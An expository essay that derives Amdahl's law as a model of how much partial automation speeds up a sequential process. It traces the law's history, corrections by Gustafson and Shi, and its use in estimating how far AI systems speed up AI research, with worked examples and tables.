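# How much partial automation speeds up a sequential process, and when the steps left to people set the limit

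## The question and where the formula comes from

In partial automation, machines take over some steps of a process and people keep doing the rest. The whole process then speeds up by less than the automated steps do, often much less. Suppose a research project has ten steps of equal length, and the researchers give nine of them to an AI system and do one themselves. Somebody still has to write the instructions, check the output and fix the mistakes, and for each of the nine steps this takes a tenth of the time the step used to take. How much faster does the project go?

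With nine tenths of the work running ten times faster, the whole project runs about 5.3 times faster. A project that used to take a hundred days now takes nineteen, with nine days for the automated work and ten for the single step that the researchers kept.

The following terms let us ask the same question about any process. A *step* is one part of a process, and the process is complete only when every step is. The *baseline effort* of a step is the time or labour it took before any automation, which is ten days in the example. The *automated share*, f, is the fraction of the total baseline effort that belonged to the steps now automated, which is 0.9 in the example. Because f measures effort and not the number of steps, it would also be 0.9 if the researchers had automated just one step that used to take ninety of the hundred days. The *non-automated remainder*, 1 − f, is the fraction of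 baseline effort in steps that people still do as before. The *residual effort ratio*, r, is the effort an automated step still takes, divided by its baseline effort. It is 0.1 in the example, and it ranges from 0 if the step now takes no effort to 1 if automation has saved none. The *speedup*, S, is the baseline effort of the whole process divided by its effort after automation.

All this assumes a *sequential* process, meaning one that needs every step and whose total effort is the sum of the effort each step takes. In a relay race, for example, the team's time is the sum of four legs, and if one runner doubles her speed, the other three legs still take as long as before. By contrast, two people painting two rooms at the same time finish when the slower one does, so speeding up the faster painter doesn't make them finish sooner. Real research has some of both. The additive case is the natural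 one to start from, and engineers already had a formula for it.

### Amdahl's argument of 1967

That formula entered computing through a 1960s dispute about how to build fast computers. Designers could try to make one processor as fast as possible, or connect many processors to share the work. Gene Amdahl, who had designed IBM's System/360 family of computers, favored the first approach. In *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law*, Amdahl (2007) recalled that IBM asked him to speak at the 1967 Spring Joint Computer Conference and compare a very fast single processor with the Illiac IV, a machine Daniel Slotnick had proposed. In the Illiac IV, a single instruction unit would drive many arithmetic units, which would all carry out the same instruction on different data.

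The printed paper, Amdahl (1967), opens with the "prophets" who had said for over a decade that the single computer had reached its limits. Amdahl based his reply largely on one statistic. About 40% of the instructions executed in production runs did what he called data management housekeeping, a fraction that had barely changed in ten years. This work seemed sequential by nature, so extra processors would not speed it up. A dedicated, special-purpose installation might cut the housekeeping by a factor of two, but Amdahl thought a factor of three highly improbable. He concluded that housekeeping alone would limit a machine to between five and seven times the sequential rate, however many processors it had.

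The paper does not show the arithmetic, but it can be reconstructed. Half of 40% is 20%, and if a fifth of the original running time cannot shrink, the whole process can run at most five times as fast. A third of 40% is about 13%, which raises the limit to seven and a half times. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed rises by nearly as much.

People who cite the law tend to leave out a further argument that Amdahl made. In physics problems, boundaries are irregular, materials are uneven, and the calculation at one point may depend on the state of its neighbours. Amdahl estimated that such irregularities would slow a parallel machine by between half an order of magnitude and a full one, compared with its performance on a textbook version of the same problem. So he doubted both that f, the parallel share of the work, was large and that r, the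 speedup of that share, would be as high as the number of processors, although he used neither symbol.

The paper that gave Amdahl's law its name contains no equations, as the editors of a 2007 reprint pointed out. Amdahl presented the formula in his talk. He recalled that it divided the whole workload by the sequential part plus one sixteenth of the parallel part, because the proposed machine had sixteen arithmetic units. A colleague's tribute in HPCwire (2015) gives the number of processors as sixty-four, with 256 planned for the finished machine. Both accounts date from decades after the talk, but the discrepancy makes little difference to the result. According to the tribute, Amdahl put the operating system's share of the work at 25% to 45% and predicted a speedup of only two to four times. With a sequential share of 25%, sixteen units give a speedup of 3.4, sixty-four give 3.8, and 256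 give just under 4. Amdahl's case rested on this effect, in which sixteen times as much arithmetic hardware raises the speedup by less than a fifth.

The debate with Slotnick became heated, and Amdahl did not remember it fondly, but he recalled that nobody challenged the formula. Some in the audience only thought that the range he had considered, with at most half of the work parallel, was a bit low. They turned out to be right. Wolfe (2015) observed in *Compilers and More* that modern programs achieve far larger speedups than Amdahl foresaw, probably because he greatly overestimated the inherently sequential fraction. Programmers learned to write code with very little sequential work. The formula has held up well despite Amdahl's poor estimate of the parallel share. The difficulty of making that estimate also matters when applying the formula to AI research, because the share of research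 that AI systems can take over is at least as hard to estimate as the share of a program that can run in parallel.

Willis Ware used the formula in a report for RAND, an American research institute, three years after the conference, and called it "Amdahl's law". Amdahl himself had regarded it as an upper limit for one type of machine, with one instruction unit and many arithmetic units, running under the operating systems of the day. He did not oppose parallel computing in general. According to the tribute in HPCwire, he was chagrined that people thought he did, and in his later years he sat on the advisory board of a company that built parallel systems.

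### From processors to any process

The rule spread beyond its original use because nothing in it is specific to computers. The tribute describes what Amdahl showed on his slides as "the standard engineering formula for applying two speeds to a fixed-size process", which suggests that engineers knew the calculation well before it had a name. The formula depends only on the share of the old time that the improved part took and the factor by which that part sped up, whether the speedup comes from more processors, a better tool or an AI system. As a professor of computer architecture, Wolfe used it to evaluate architectural innovations of every sort.

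The two-number model of automation is therefore Amdahl's law in different notation. Amdahl's parallel share becomes the automated share f, and r is the inverse of the speedup of the improved part. The overall speedup is S = 1/((1 − f) + f·r). A part that runs sixteen times faster takes a sixteenth of its old time, so r is about 0.06. The AI system in the opening example reduces its steps to a tenth of the work, so r is 0.1. Using r instead of its inverse gives the same results but draws attention to the right quantity, the work that remains. In 1967 a computer designer could get at least an optimistic figure for the speedup of the parallel part from the number of arithmetic units. A step in a research project has no such count, so somebody has to find out how much work it still requires.

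Two later objections to Amdahl's law affect how far it applies outside computing. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported on three scientific programs at Sandia National Laboratories in which the sequential share was between 0.4% and 0.8%. On a machine with 1,024 processors, the law would allow these programs speedups of roughly 110 to 200, but Gustafson reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. His measurements were sound, but he let the problem grow with the machine, whereas Amdahl's formula holds its size fixed. Scientists who get a more powerful computer usually give it a bigger problem, with a finer grid or more time steps, so the parallel part of the work grows while the sequential part stays about the same. Gustafson was therefore measuring how much more work a machine can do in a given time, while Amdahl's formula gives how much sooner it can finish a given job. A research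 group that automates some of its steps can likewise finish its planned project earlier or take on a more ambitious one. The opening example, and S as defined above, concern finishing the planned project earlier.

The other objection comes from Wolfe, who wanted to retire the law. One of his reasons was that it leaves out overhead, the time spent starting parallel tasks and synchronizing them. The sequential version of the program had no such overhead, so it shouldn't be counted as part of the old sequential work. In automated research, the counterpart is the time people spend instructing an AI system and checking its output. The version of the formula with r handles this better than the one that counts processors, because r covers all the time an automated step still takes, including time spent on work that nobody had to do before. Most of Wolfe's other reasons, such as the effect of cache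 memory and the mix of different processors on one chip, matter to hardware designers and have no close analogue in research.

### Why forecasters of AI progress need the calculation

AI companies now use their own systems to build the next ones. Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models write most of the code it merges, and that the typical engineer merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Forecasters care about such figures because better AI systems could speed up AI research, which would then produce better systems sooner. The strength of this feedback loop depends on how much the research as a whole speeds up, which can't be determined from a count of lines of code.

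Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, argues that eight times more code does not mean eight times more research, because coding is only part of the job. If coding took half of a researcher's time, as Kwa assumes, and each piece of code now takes an eighth as long to produce, the formula gives a speedup of about 1.8. Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic's researchers is higher, at around 2.5, but still far below eight. It is higher because his models let people shift their hours between coding and other work instead of holding the mix of tasks fixed. Anthropic also says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

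Anthropic also invokes Amdahl's law by name. As Claude produced more code, the company found that human code review had become a new bottleneck. Forecasters using the formula have to decide where to count this review. If engineers reviewed code before and still do so in the same way, review is a separate step and belongs in the non-automated remainder. If they do extra checking only because an AI system wrote the code, that checking is part of the time the automated step still takes and belongs in r. Either treatment can be defensible, but counting the same hours in both places would understate the speedup, and leaving them out of both would overstate it.

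### What AI research consists of

To estimate f at all, one needs a list of the steps. Economists who study automation usually turn to O*NET, an American database of about 1,000 occupations and their tasks, but Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) finds it far too coarse for this purpose. Its first entry for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything such a scientist does. The research organisation Epoch AI drew up a list of its own, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. Envisioning gives the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. An earlier attempt started from the researchers themselves: Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight of them about their daily work and arrived at six areas that cover much the same ground. Put together,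 and with waiting time added, the activities are roughly these:

- **Ideas:** studying other people's work, forming hypotheses, thinking of improvements to a system.
- **Code:** writing prototypes, building datasets, finding and fixing errors, making a system efficient enough to run at scale.
- **Experiments:** planning them in detail, allocating computing power, launching training runs and watching for faults.
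- **Waiting for computation:** the time that passes while a model trains or a test runs.
- **Analysis:** working out whether the results support the hypothesis and why the system behaved as it did.
- **Decisions:** setting priorities, choosing which results to trust and what to try on a larger scale, and explaining all this to colleagues.

Unlike the other steps, waiting is nobody's task, so whether it counts depends on the unit of effort. A training run that goes on over the weekend takes almost no labour but two days of calendar time, and no improvement in coding will shorten it. An estimate of f in labour hours can therefore differ a great deal from one in calendar time for the same project. A forecaster who wants to know when the next AI system will arrive needs the estimate in calendar time.

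Hours can also mislead by understating how much a step matters. The researchers Owen interviewed spent relatively little dedicated time on high-level planning, yet they regarded it as crucial to a project's productivity and hard to automate. If planning takes 5% of the baseline effort and everything else comes to take no time, the formula gives a speedup of twenty. This assumes that the same few hours of planning are still enough when results come in twenty times faster.

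## Deriving the speedup formula

The twentyfold speedup for a project in which people keep only the planning comes from S = 1/((1 − f) + f·r) with f = 0.95 and r = 0. The formula is the total effort before automation divided by the total effort after it.

1. Set the total baseline effort to 1. The unit doesn't matter because S is a ratio, so a project of a hundred days and one of ten thousand hours give the same result.
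2. Of this total, f belonged to the automated steps and 1 − f to the steps people keep.
3. After automation, people still put 1 − f into their own steps, while the effort in the automated steps shrinks from f to f·r.
4. The new total is (1 − f) + f·r.
5. Dividing the old total by the new one gives S = 1/((1 − f) + f·r).

Rearranging the denominator gives S = 1/(1 − f(1 − r)). Automating a step saves a fraction 1 − r of its original effort, so automation saves a fraction f(1 − r) of the whole project's effort.

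In the opening example, f is 0.9 and r is 0.1. The kept step takes 0.1 and the automated steps take 0.09, so the new total is 0.19 and S is 1/0.19, or 5.26. The second form gives the same answer, since automation saves 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the effort and leaves 0.19. *Parallel Performance Basics*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Systems, describes a program with the same f. The program takes ten seconds on one processor core, and nine seconds of that work can be shared among several cores. It would take 1.9 seconds on ten cores and still take 1.09 seconds on a hundred, because one second of the work stays on a single core.

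The table gives S for a range of values.

| Automated share f | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.01 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 1.90 | 6.90 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | no limit |

Along each row, f stays the same while the automated steps take less effort. With half the work automated, S rises from 1.33 to 1.82 as r falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but reducing r to 0 raises it no further than 2. In the first column, automating all of the work instead of half raises S only from 1.33 to 2, because every automated step still takes half its old effort. Large speedups occur only near the bottom right, where f is close to 1 and r is close to 0.

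Some values appear twice because S depends only on the product f(1 − r). Automating half the work and saving 90% of its effort (f = 0.5, r = 0.1) gives the same speedup, 1.82, as automating 90% of the work and saving half its effort (f = 0.9, r = 0.5).

Near the bottom right, small errors in f change the speedup a lot. With r at 0.01, the speedup is 16.8 if f is 0.95 and 50.3 if f is 0.99. Few people could claim to know f that precisely for a research project. Gustafson called the curve for 1,024 processors "unforgivingly steep" in this region. His graph shows a speedup of 91 for a program with 1% sequential work and 48 for one with 2%.

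Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applied the formula to whole fields of science. If AI makes 40% of the work ninety times faster, the overall speedup is about 1.65. For pure mathematics, Duraisamy guessed that perhaps 90% of the bottleneck lies in deep thinking and routine labour, and that AI could plausibly make the field ten times faster. But with f at 0.9, S reaches ten only if the automated work takes no effort. If mathematicians still had to spend a tenth of the old effort on it, the speedup would be about 5.3.

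A related mistake is to treat the speedup on tasks people give to an AI system as the overall speedup. That figure is 1/r, and it equals S only in the bottom row of the table, where f is 1. METR (2026) acknowledged this problem in an exploratory analysis of transcripts from seven of its technical staff who used Claude Code, a coding agent. The transcripts leave out the work they did without AI, so METR thought its estimate of time savings probably overstated the total gain.

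### Many steps with different speedups

Real automation rarely divides work into just two groups. An AI system might search the literature in a hundredth of the time, halve the time for debugging and make no difference to a meeting. To handle this, give each step a weight w, which is its share of baseline effort, and its own ratio r, which is 1 if people do the step as before. The weights add up to 1. After automation each step takes w·r, so

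S = 1/(w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + w₃·r₃ + …).

Since a single step speeds up by a factor of 1/r, S is the weighted harmonic mean of the step speedups, which is the reciprocal of the weighted average of their reciprocals. John proved in *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance* that this mean gives the correct overall speedup for a set of computer programs when the weights are shares of running time on the old machine.

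The ordinary average can be far off. Suppose a project takes 200 hours, and automation makes half of the work a hundred times faster while the other half stays as it was. The average of 100 and 1 is 50.5. But the automated half now takes one hour and the other half still takes a hundred, so the project takes 101 hours and S is 1.98. The ordinary average is too high because it weights the two speedups equally, although the automated work takes up only one of the remaining 101 hours.

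In one of John's examples, five programs together take 2,000 seconds on an old machine and 1,800 on a new one, so the new machine is 1.11 times as fast overall. The individual speedups are 2, 1, 4, 0.8 and 1.25. Their plain average is 1.81, which is too high because the program that slowed down took half the old running time. That program's r is 1/0.8, or 1.25, and the formula also works for a step that automation makes slower.

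Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, found that most of the work presented at MICRO'23, a computer architecture conference, did not state how it had combined its results. The choice of average matters a lot when one result is much larger than the rest. If two programs take equally long to run and only one becomes ten times faster, the ordinary average of their speedups is 5.5, while the harmonic mean is 1.8, which matches the change in total running time. Nematallah also pointed out that when ten values have equal weight, raising one of them without limit increases their harmonic mean by at most 11%.

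A more realistic project might have 20% of its baseline effort in steps that become a hundred times faster, 50% in steps that become twice as fast and 30% in steps that stay as they are. The new total is

0.2 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.002 + 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.552,

so S is 1.81. The hundredfold speedup has already done nearly all it can, and making those steps free would only raise S to 1.82. Making the twofold steps four times faster would raise it to 2.34.

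This project also fits the formula with only f and r if r is the average over all the automated steps, weighted by baseline effort. The automated share is 0.7, and the automated steps now take 0.252, so r is 0.252/0.7 = 0.36 and S is again 1.81. An r of 0.36 can therefore describe a project where some automated steps now take almost no effort and others have barely improved.

Interpreting advertised speedups also requires the weights. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) discussed such claims in chip design, where the software company Synopsys has reported speeding up one selected workflow by up to fifty times. Wang warned that such figures do not measure an equal reduction in chip delivery time, and that it is unsafe to compare or multiply them because the companies measured different things. For instance, if the workflow took a fifth of the baseline effort, making it fifty times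 faster would give an overall speedup of only 1.24.

### Why f must be a share of baseline effort

People most often go wrong with the formula when they measure f. Some count steps instead of baseline effort. If researchers automate nine of ten steps, but the tenth took 60 of the original 100 days, f is 0.4. With r at 0.1, S is 1.56, whereas counting steps would give an f of 0.9 and an S of 5.26.

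Using today's working time to estimate f is a subtler mistake, because automation changes how people divide their time. In the opening example, researchers now spend nine days out of nineteen on the automated steps, so those steps' share of effort after automation, g, is 0.474, although f is 0.9. Someone who put 0.474 into the formula as f would get a speedup of 1.74, about a third of the true value.

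The error grows as the automation improves. If r falls to 0.01 in the same project, the automated steps take up 8% of the researchers' time. An observer who mistook this 8% for f would conclude that AI had made the project 1.09 times as fast, when the correct figure is 9.2.

There is a correct formula for shares measured after automation. Take one hour of work as people do it today. They spend a fraction g of it on automated steps, and without automation the same work would have taken g/r hours. The remaining 1 − g would have taken just as long as it does now. An hour of today's work therefore corresponds to (1 − g) + g/r hours of baseline effort, and

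S = (1 − g) + g/r.

For the opening example this gives 0.526 + 4.737 = 5.26, as expected. Gustafson published the same formula for parallel computers and credited it to E. Barsis, a colleague at Sandia. The formula is an average of the step speedups, weighted by each step's share of the time after automation. John proved that such an average is also correct, so speedups can be averaged with the right weights.

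*LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) shows that the estimated gain depends heavily on whether time shares are measured before or after people start using AI. Suppose AI makes a person five times faster at tasks that take up 10% of their time, and all tasks must be done in fixed proportions. If the 10% describes their time before AI, output rises by 8.7%. If it describes their time with AI, output rises by 40%. A survey that asks people what share of their work they do with AI, but not how they divided their time before, doesn't establish which figure applies.

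Computer scientists made the same mistake. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, considered a program that runs on ten processors and spends 60% of its running time on sequential work. Entering this 60% into Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 1.6. But if the program runs for ten seconds, a single processor would need six seconds for the sequential part and forty for the rest, so the true speedup is 4.6 and the sequential share of baseline effort is 13%.

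Shi thought that this confusion also explained Gustafson's apparent exception to Amdahl's law. The sequential shares Gustafson reported, 0.4% to 0.8%, match shares of his programs' running time on the parallel machine. Enlarging the problems had raised f, so on a single processor the sequential part would have taken less than a thousandth of a percent of the running time. With these smaller shares, Amdahl's formula gives speedups of 1,016 to 1,020, almost exactly what Gustafson observed.

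Records of current work naturally yield g. In a note on the limits of its measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, METR (2026) listed what one would have to time to estimate a research speedup. The list includes prompting the systems, waiting for their output, checking it and writing code by hand. People spend all of this time today, so an analyst who adds it up has to use the formula for g or first convert g to f using f = (g/r)/((1 − g) + g/r).

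The two formulas agree only if people still do the tasks in the old proportions. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who has eight hours a day to write documents and pull requests (proposed code changes). Each used to take an hour, and the engineer wrote four of each. With AI, a pull request takes half an hour. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of task, and so writes four documents and eight pull requests. Here f, g and r are all 0.5. The old day's tasks would now take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33. The new day's tasks take eight hours but would have taken twelve without AI, a speedup of 1.5. If the engineer had kept writing equal numbers of documents and pull requests, g would have fallen to a third, and both formulas would have given 1.33.

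### Finishing one project sooner or finishing more of them

S describes how much faster a single project finishes, but it can also describe how much more a staff of fixed size produces. Suppose a laboratory has 1,900 researcher-days a year and each project takes 100 of them. Before automation, it completes 19 projects a year. With f = 0.9 and r = 0.1, a project takes 19 researcher-days, so the laboratory completes 100 a year. Output rises by a factor of 5.26, the same factor by which the effort per project falls.

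To get this increase, the staff must spend 1,000 days a year on the step that AI cannot do, which is more than half of their time. They used to spend 190 days a year on it, ten for each of nineteen projects. The formula therefore assumes that researchers who used to do the automated steps can do the remaining one as well as the colleagues who did it before.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove a more general version of this equivalence in *Formal Uplift*. They compare the factor by which AI reduces the time needed to produce a given amount of value with the factor by which it increases the value a person can produce in a given time. The two factors are equal if doing twice as much of every task produces twice as much value. If a second project is worth less than the first, perhaps because the best idea went into the first, the factors may differ, and a laboratory that finishes 5.26 times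 as many projects may not produce 5.26 times as much value.

To estimate the output of a fixed staff, a laboratory needs to measure f and r in labour hours rather than calendar time, which determines when a single project finishes.

### The assumptions

The derivation relies on four assumptions:

- The set of steps stays the same. People neither drop steps nor switch to a method that needs different ones. Shi gives the example of a sorting method whose work grows with the square of the length of the list. Dividing the list among several processors reduces the total number of comparisons, so the program can speed up by more than the number of processors. Part of that gain comes from the better method, and a single processor could have had it too.
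- The proportions between the steps stay the same. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists a fixed division between sequential and parallel work among the law's assumptions and argues that it no longer fits modern hardware. Duraisamy makes the same assumption for science, while allowing that the proportions could shift once AI passes some threshold. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the formula to AI agents, treats the novel part of a task as the part that people must do themselves. The paper also mentions Gustafson's alternative of taking on more work in the same time, which here means more routine problems and so a different mix.
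- The efforts add up. No two steps overlap, and speeding up one step does not change how long another takes. In chip design, according to Wang, constructing a candidate design and establishing that it is acceptable run on separate clocks that overlap. Elapsed time is then shorter than the sum of the two. Wang also notes that an AI agent can produce more candidates than engineers can inspect, so faster generation may lengthen the wait for inspection.
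- The quality of the result stays the same. Wang describes an assistant that rewrites part of a chip design within minutes and whose code passes the original tests. The change may still affect how the chip resets or slow down a different part of the circuit. Wang therefore proposes timing the work until a responsible reviewer can accept the change under the original requirements. If the engineers stop the clock when the code appears, they leave out work they still have to do, and the speedup they calculate is too high.

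## When the remaining human steps set the limit

Under these assumptions, the effort that remains after automation has two parts, 1 − f for the steps people keep and f·r for the automated ones. The larger part limits the speedup more. In the opening example they are almost equal, at ten days and nine. If the researchers had automated only half of that project, their own steps would take fifty days and the automated ones five, so even a flawless AI system could save them only five more days.

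The steps people kept and the automated steps take equal effort when 1 − f = f·r, which gives f = 1/(1 + r). This share is the *crossover*. The steps people kept take more effort than the automated ones only below it. At the crossover, each group takes r/(1 + r), so the total is 2r/(1 + r) and the speedup is (1 + r)/(2r).

| Residual effort ratio r | Crossover | S at the crossover | S with every step automated |
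|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 5.5 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 10.5 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 50.5 | 100 |

As automated steps get faster, the crossover moves to a higher share of automated work. A laboratory that has automated 93% of its work is past the crossover if r is 0.1, so the automated steps take up most of its time. If a better AI system then reduces r to 0.05, the steps left to people take up most of the time again, even though the human work hasn't changed.

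Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, applied the law to chips with many processor cores. For a program with 99% parallel work, they calculated speedups of 14, 39, 72 and 91 on 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 cores. Here r is one divided by the number of cores, so the crossover for this program is at 99 cores. Going from 16 to 64 cores nearly triples the speedup, because the parallel work still takes most of the time. Going from 256 to 1,024 cores, also a fourfold increase, raises the speedup by only about a quarter.

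### The two ceilings

If the automated steps take no effort, S is 1/(1 − f). If every step is automated, S is 1/r. These are the two *ceilings*, and when f is below 1 and r is between 0 and 1, S lies below both. It lies below 1/(1 − f) because the automated steps add f·r to the denominator. It lies below 1/r because the denominator also equals r + (1 − f)(1 − r). Every step takes at least a fraction r of its baseline effort, and the steps people keep take the remaining 1 − r as well.

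The lower ceiling gives a quick estimate of S, because S is always between half that ceiling and the ceiling itself. With f at 0.95 and r at 0.2, the ceilings are 20 and 5, so S must be between 2.5 and 5, and the formula gives 4.17. The estimate is least accurate when the two ceilings are equal. In the opening example, both are 10 and S is 5.26.

Economists have a more general version of the ceiling 1/(1 − f). Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, modelled an economy in which every task is essential, so infinite output on some tasks but not all still leaves total production finite. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives the example of inverting matrices, which computers do very quickly, although people must still decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of Jones's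 argument, uses the example of software, which makes up about 2% of the US economy. If software became free, the formula would give a one-time gain of about 2%.

The summary also reports an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The formula would allow GDP to double, but it assumes that people can move to the remaining work without loss, which is much less plausible for a whole economy than for a research team.

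The ceiling 1/r matters most when people hand over whole tasks. OpenAI announced that its leading models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval benchmark about a hundred times faster than experts. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculated that if an expert reviews every output, review time alone limits GPT-5 to a speedup of 3.6. This limit corresponds to an r of about 0.28 and would hold even if the model never made a mistake.

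Quoting only one ceiling can therefore be misleading. *The 20x Ceiling*, an anonymous blog post by "just a tourist", takes its title from the case where AI can handle 95% of the work. The post then uses a survey in which rework took up 37% of the time AI had saved workers. If the automated work takes no other effort, r is 0.37 and the speedup can't exceed 2.7, even with everything automated. At f = 0.95, the speedup is 2.5, an eighth of the 20x in the title.

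### Why the order of limits matters

Even a small r limits S when f is close to 1. With r at 0.01, raising f from 0.99 to 0.999 takes S from 50 to 91, and S never exceeds 100. Leaving r out, which sets it to 0, would make the same change take S from 100 to 1,000, and S would grow without bound as f nears 1.

The order in which a forecaster takes the two limits therefore matters. If the forecaster sets r to zero and then lets f approach 1, the speedup grows without bound. If r stays fixed above zero as f approaches 1, the speedup approaches 1/r, so it can grow without bound only if r also approaches zero.

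Leaving out r has little effect on the calculated speedup when f is well below the crossover. At f = 0.9, it raises the result from 9.2 to 10, but at f = 0.999 it raises it from 91 to 1,000. *The Novelty Bottleneck* finds a similar break in its model of AI agents, where human effort either grows in proportion to the size of the task or stays constant, with no intermediate case.

### Why late automation seems to pay explosively

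The return to automating a little more is the derivative of S with respect to f:

dS/df = (1 − r)S².

The gain from automating a little more of the work grows with the square of the speedup already achieved. If automated steps take a tenth of their original time (r = 0.1), automating the first 1% of the work raises the overall speedup, S, by 0.009. Going from 50% to 51% raises it by 0.03, going from 90% to 91% by 0.26, and going from 99% to 100% by 0.83.

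In a project that used to take 100 days, automating one more day's worth of work saves 0.9 days, whether people automate it early or late. At the start, that is less than 1% of the project's length. Once people have automated 99% of the work, the project takes 10.9 days, and the same 0.9 days are about 8% of it. Someone waiting for a single project gains equally from each step, but a laboratory that wants to complete as many projects as possible in a year gains far more from the last steps, because the same saving is a larger share of a shorter project.

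Doubling the maximum speedup from 1 to 2 requires automating half the work, while doubling it from 10 to 20 requires automating only another 5%, going from 90% to 95%. The blog post on the 20x ceiling is therefore wrong to say that this last step "only doubles" the maximum and to call it diminishing returns. Returns diminish when f stays fixed and r falls, as with Hill and Marty's extra cores.

Jones concludes that faster economic growth requires automating the vast majority of "weak links", the essential tasks that hold back the rest, and that this delays the large gains. In simulations by Jones and Tonetti, growth becomes explosive only once the last weak link is automated. Before then, an observer could easily mistake slow progress for evidence that automation doesn't work.

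How much the last few percent of automation adds to the overall speedup S depends on r, the fraction of its original time that an automated step still takes. If r is 0, raising the automated share f from 98% to 99% increases S from 50 to 100, and raising it to 99.5% increases S to 200. If r is above zero, the gain in S per unit of f rises to at most (1 − r)/r², when f is 1 and no steps are left to automate. For r = 0.1 this maximum is 90, or 0.9 per percentage point of the work.

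Gustafson made the same calculation for parallel computers. He put the slope of the speedup curve at about −N² for N processors when there is almost no sequential work, which agrees in magnitude with (1 − r)/r² for r = 1/N. With 1,024 processors, a sequential share of 0.25% reduces the speedup from 1,024 to 288.

### Which number to improve

A laboratory can try to automate more of its steps or to reduce the effort that its automated steps still take. Suppose it can either automate half of the work people still do, at the same r, or halve r. The first option saves half of (1 − f)(1 − r) and the second saves half of f·r, so automating more work saves more exactly when f + r is below 1.

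With r at 0.1 and f at 0.8, the speedup is 3.57. Halving the share left to people (1 − f) raises it to 5.26, and halving r raises it to 4.17, so the laboratory should automate more steps. With f at 0.99, the speedup is 9.17. Halving the share left to people raises it only to 9.57, while halving r raises it to 16.8. In the opening example, f + r is exactly 1, and either change gives a speedup of 6.9.

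It is simpler to apply the rule by comparing f with 1 − r, the fraction of the original effort that automating a step saves. S depends on their product, so the same increase raises S more when it is made to the smaller number. A laboratory that has automated 80% of its work and saves 90% of the effort on that work should therefore automate more, but if it has already automated 99%, it should work on increasing the savings instead.

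The rule compares equal proportional cuts but doesn't account for the effort each one takes. If halving r takes a month and halving the remainder takes three years, the laboratory may do better to reduce r first, even when f + r is below 1.

The dividing line, f = 1 − r, lies slightly below the crossover because automating a step leaves some of its effort in place. A laboratory could also help people do their remaining steps twice as fast without automating them, perhaps by reorganising the work. This halves the remainder, which speeds up the process more than halving r does whenever f is below the crossover.

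Hill and Marty studied the equivalent choice for chips, where designers can combine the resources of several small cores into one large core for the sequential work. They assumed that making a core three times as fast takes nine times the resources. Even so, for a program whose work is 97.5% parallel, on a chip with room for 256 small cores, devoting about a quarter of the chip to one fast core gives a speedup of 125, compared with about 35 when all the cores are small.

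This speedup is well above 40, the value of 1/(1 − f), because the sequential work no longer runs at its old speed. Likewise, that ceiling applies to partial automation only while people do the remaining steps as before. The large core is worthwhile because all the small ones would otherwise sit idle while a single slow core did the sequential work. Hill and Marty advised researchers to increase f, but also to speed up sequential work even when that takes a lot of resources. A laboratory whose AI systems wait for one human decision might similarly assign more experienced people to that decision than it would seem to warrant on its own.

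### When later steps are harder to automate

So far, we have assumed that each newly automated step has the same r. In practice, people tend to automate the easiest steps first and leave the difficult ones. Amdahl made a similar point about bottlenecks in sequential computers. He wrote that it is difficult to foresee how they will be solved, because "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks." He added that engineers had nevertheless overcome one bottleneck after another.

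Suppose people automate the steps in order of difficulty, and the ratio rises evenly from 0 for the first step to 1 for the last. Once they have automated a share f, the average ratio of the automated steps is f/2, so those steps take f²/2 and the whole process takes

1 − f + f²/2.

Automating half the work gives a speedup of 1.6, and automating 80% gives 1.92. Automating everything only doubles the speed, because half the original total remains. The gains from further automation also no longer grow rapidly as f approaches 1. The derivative of the speedup is now (1 − f)S², which falls to zero because the last step takes as much effort after automation as before.

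A forecaster who extrapolated from the early steps here would overestimate the ceiling. When half the steps are automated, their average r is 0.25, which suggests a ceiling of 4, twice the true one. The speedup also depends on how r rises. If r rises as the ninth power of a step's position in the order, most steps take almost no time once automated, and only the last few are hard. Automating 90% of the work then gives a speedup of 7.4, and automating all of it gives 10.

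Automating a step may be worthwhile even if it saves nothing at first, because the machine can improve later. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms switch a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity.

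In the example with the evenly rising ratio, suppose the machines improve until every automated step takes a tenth of the time it took when first automated. The speedup would rise from 1.6 to 1.95 if people had automated only the first half of the work, and from 2 to 20 if they had automated all of it.

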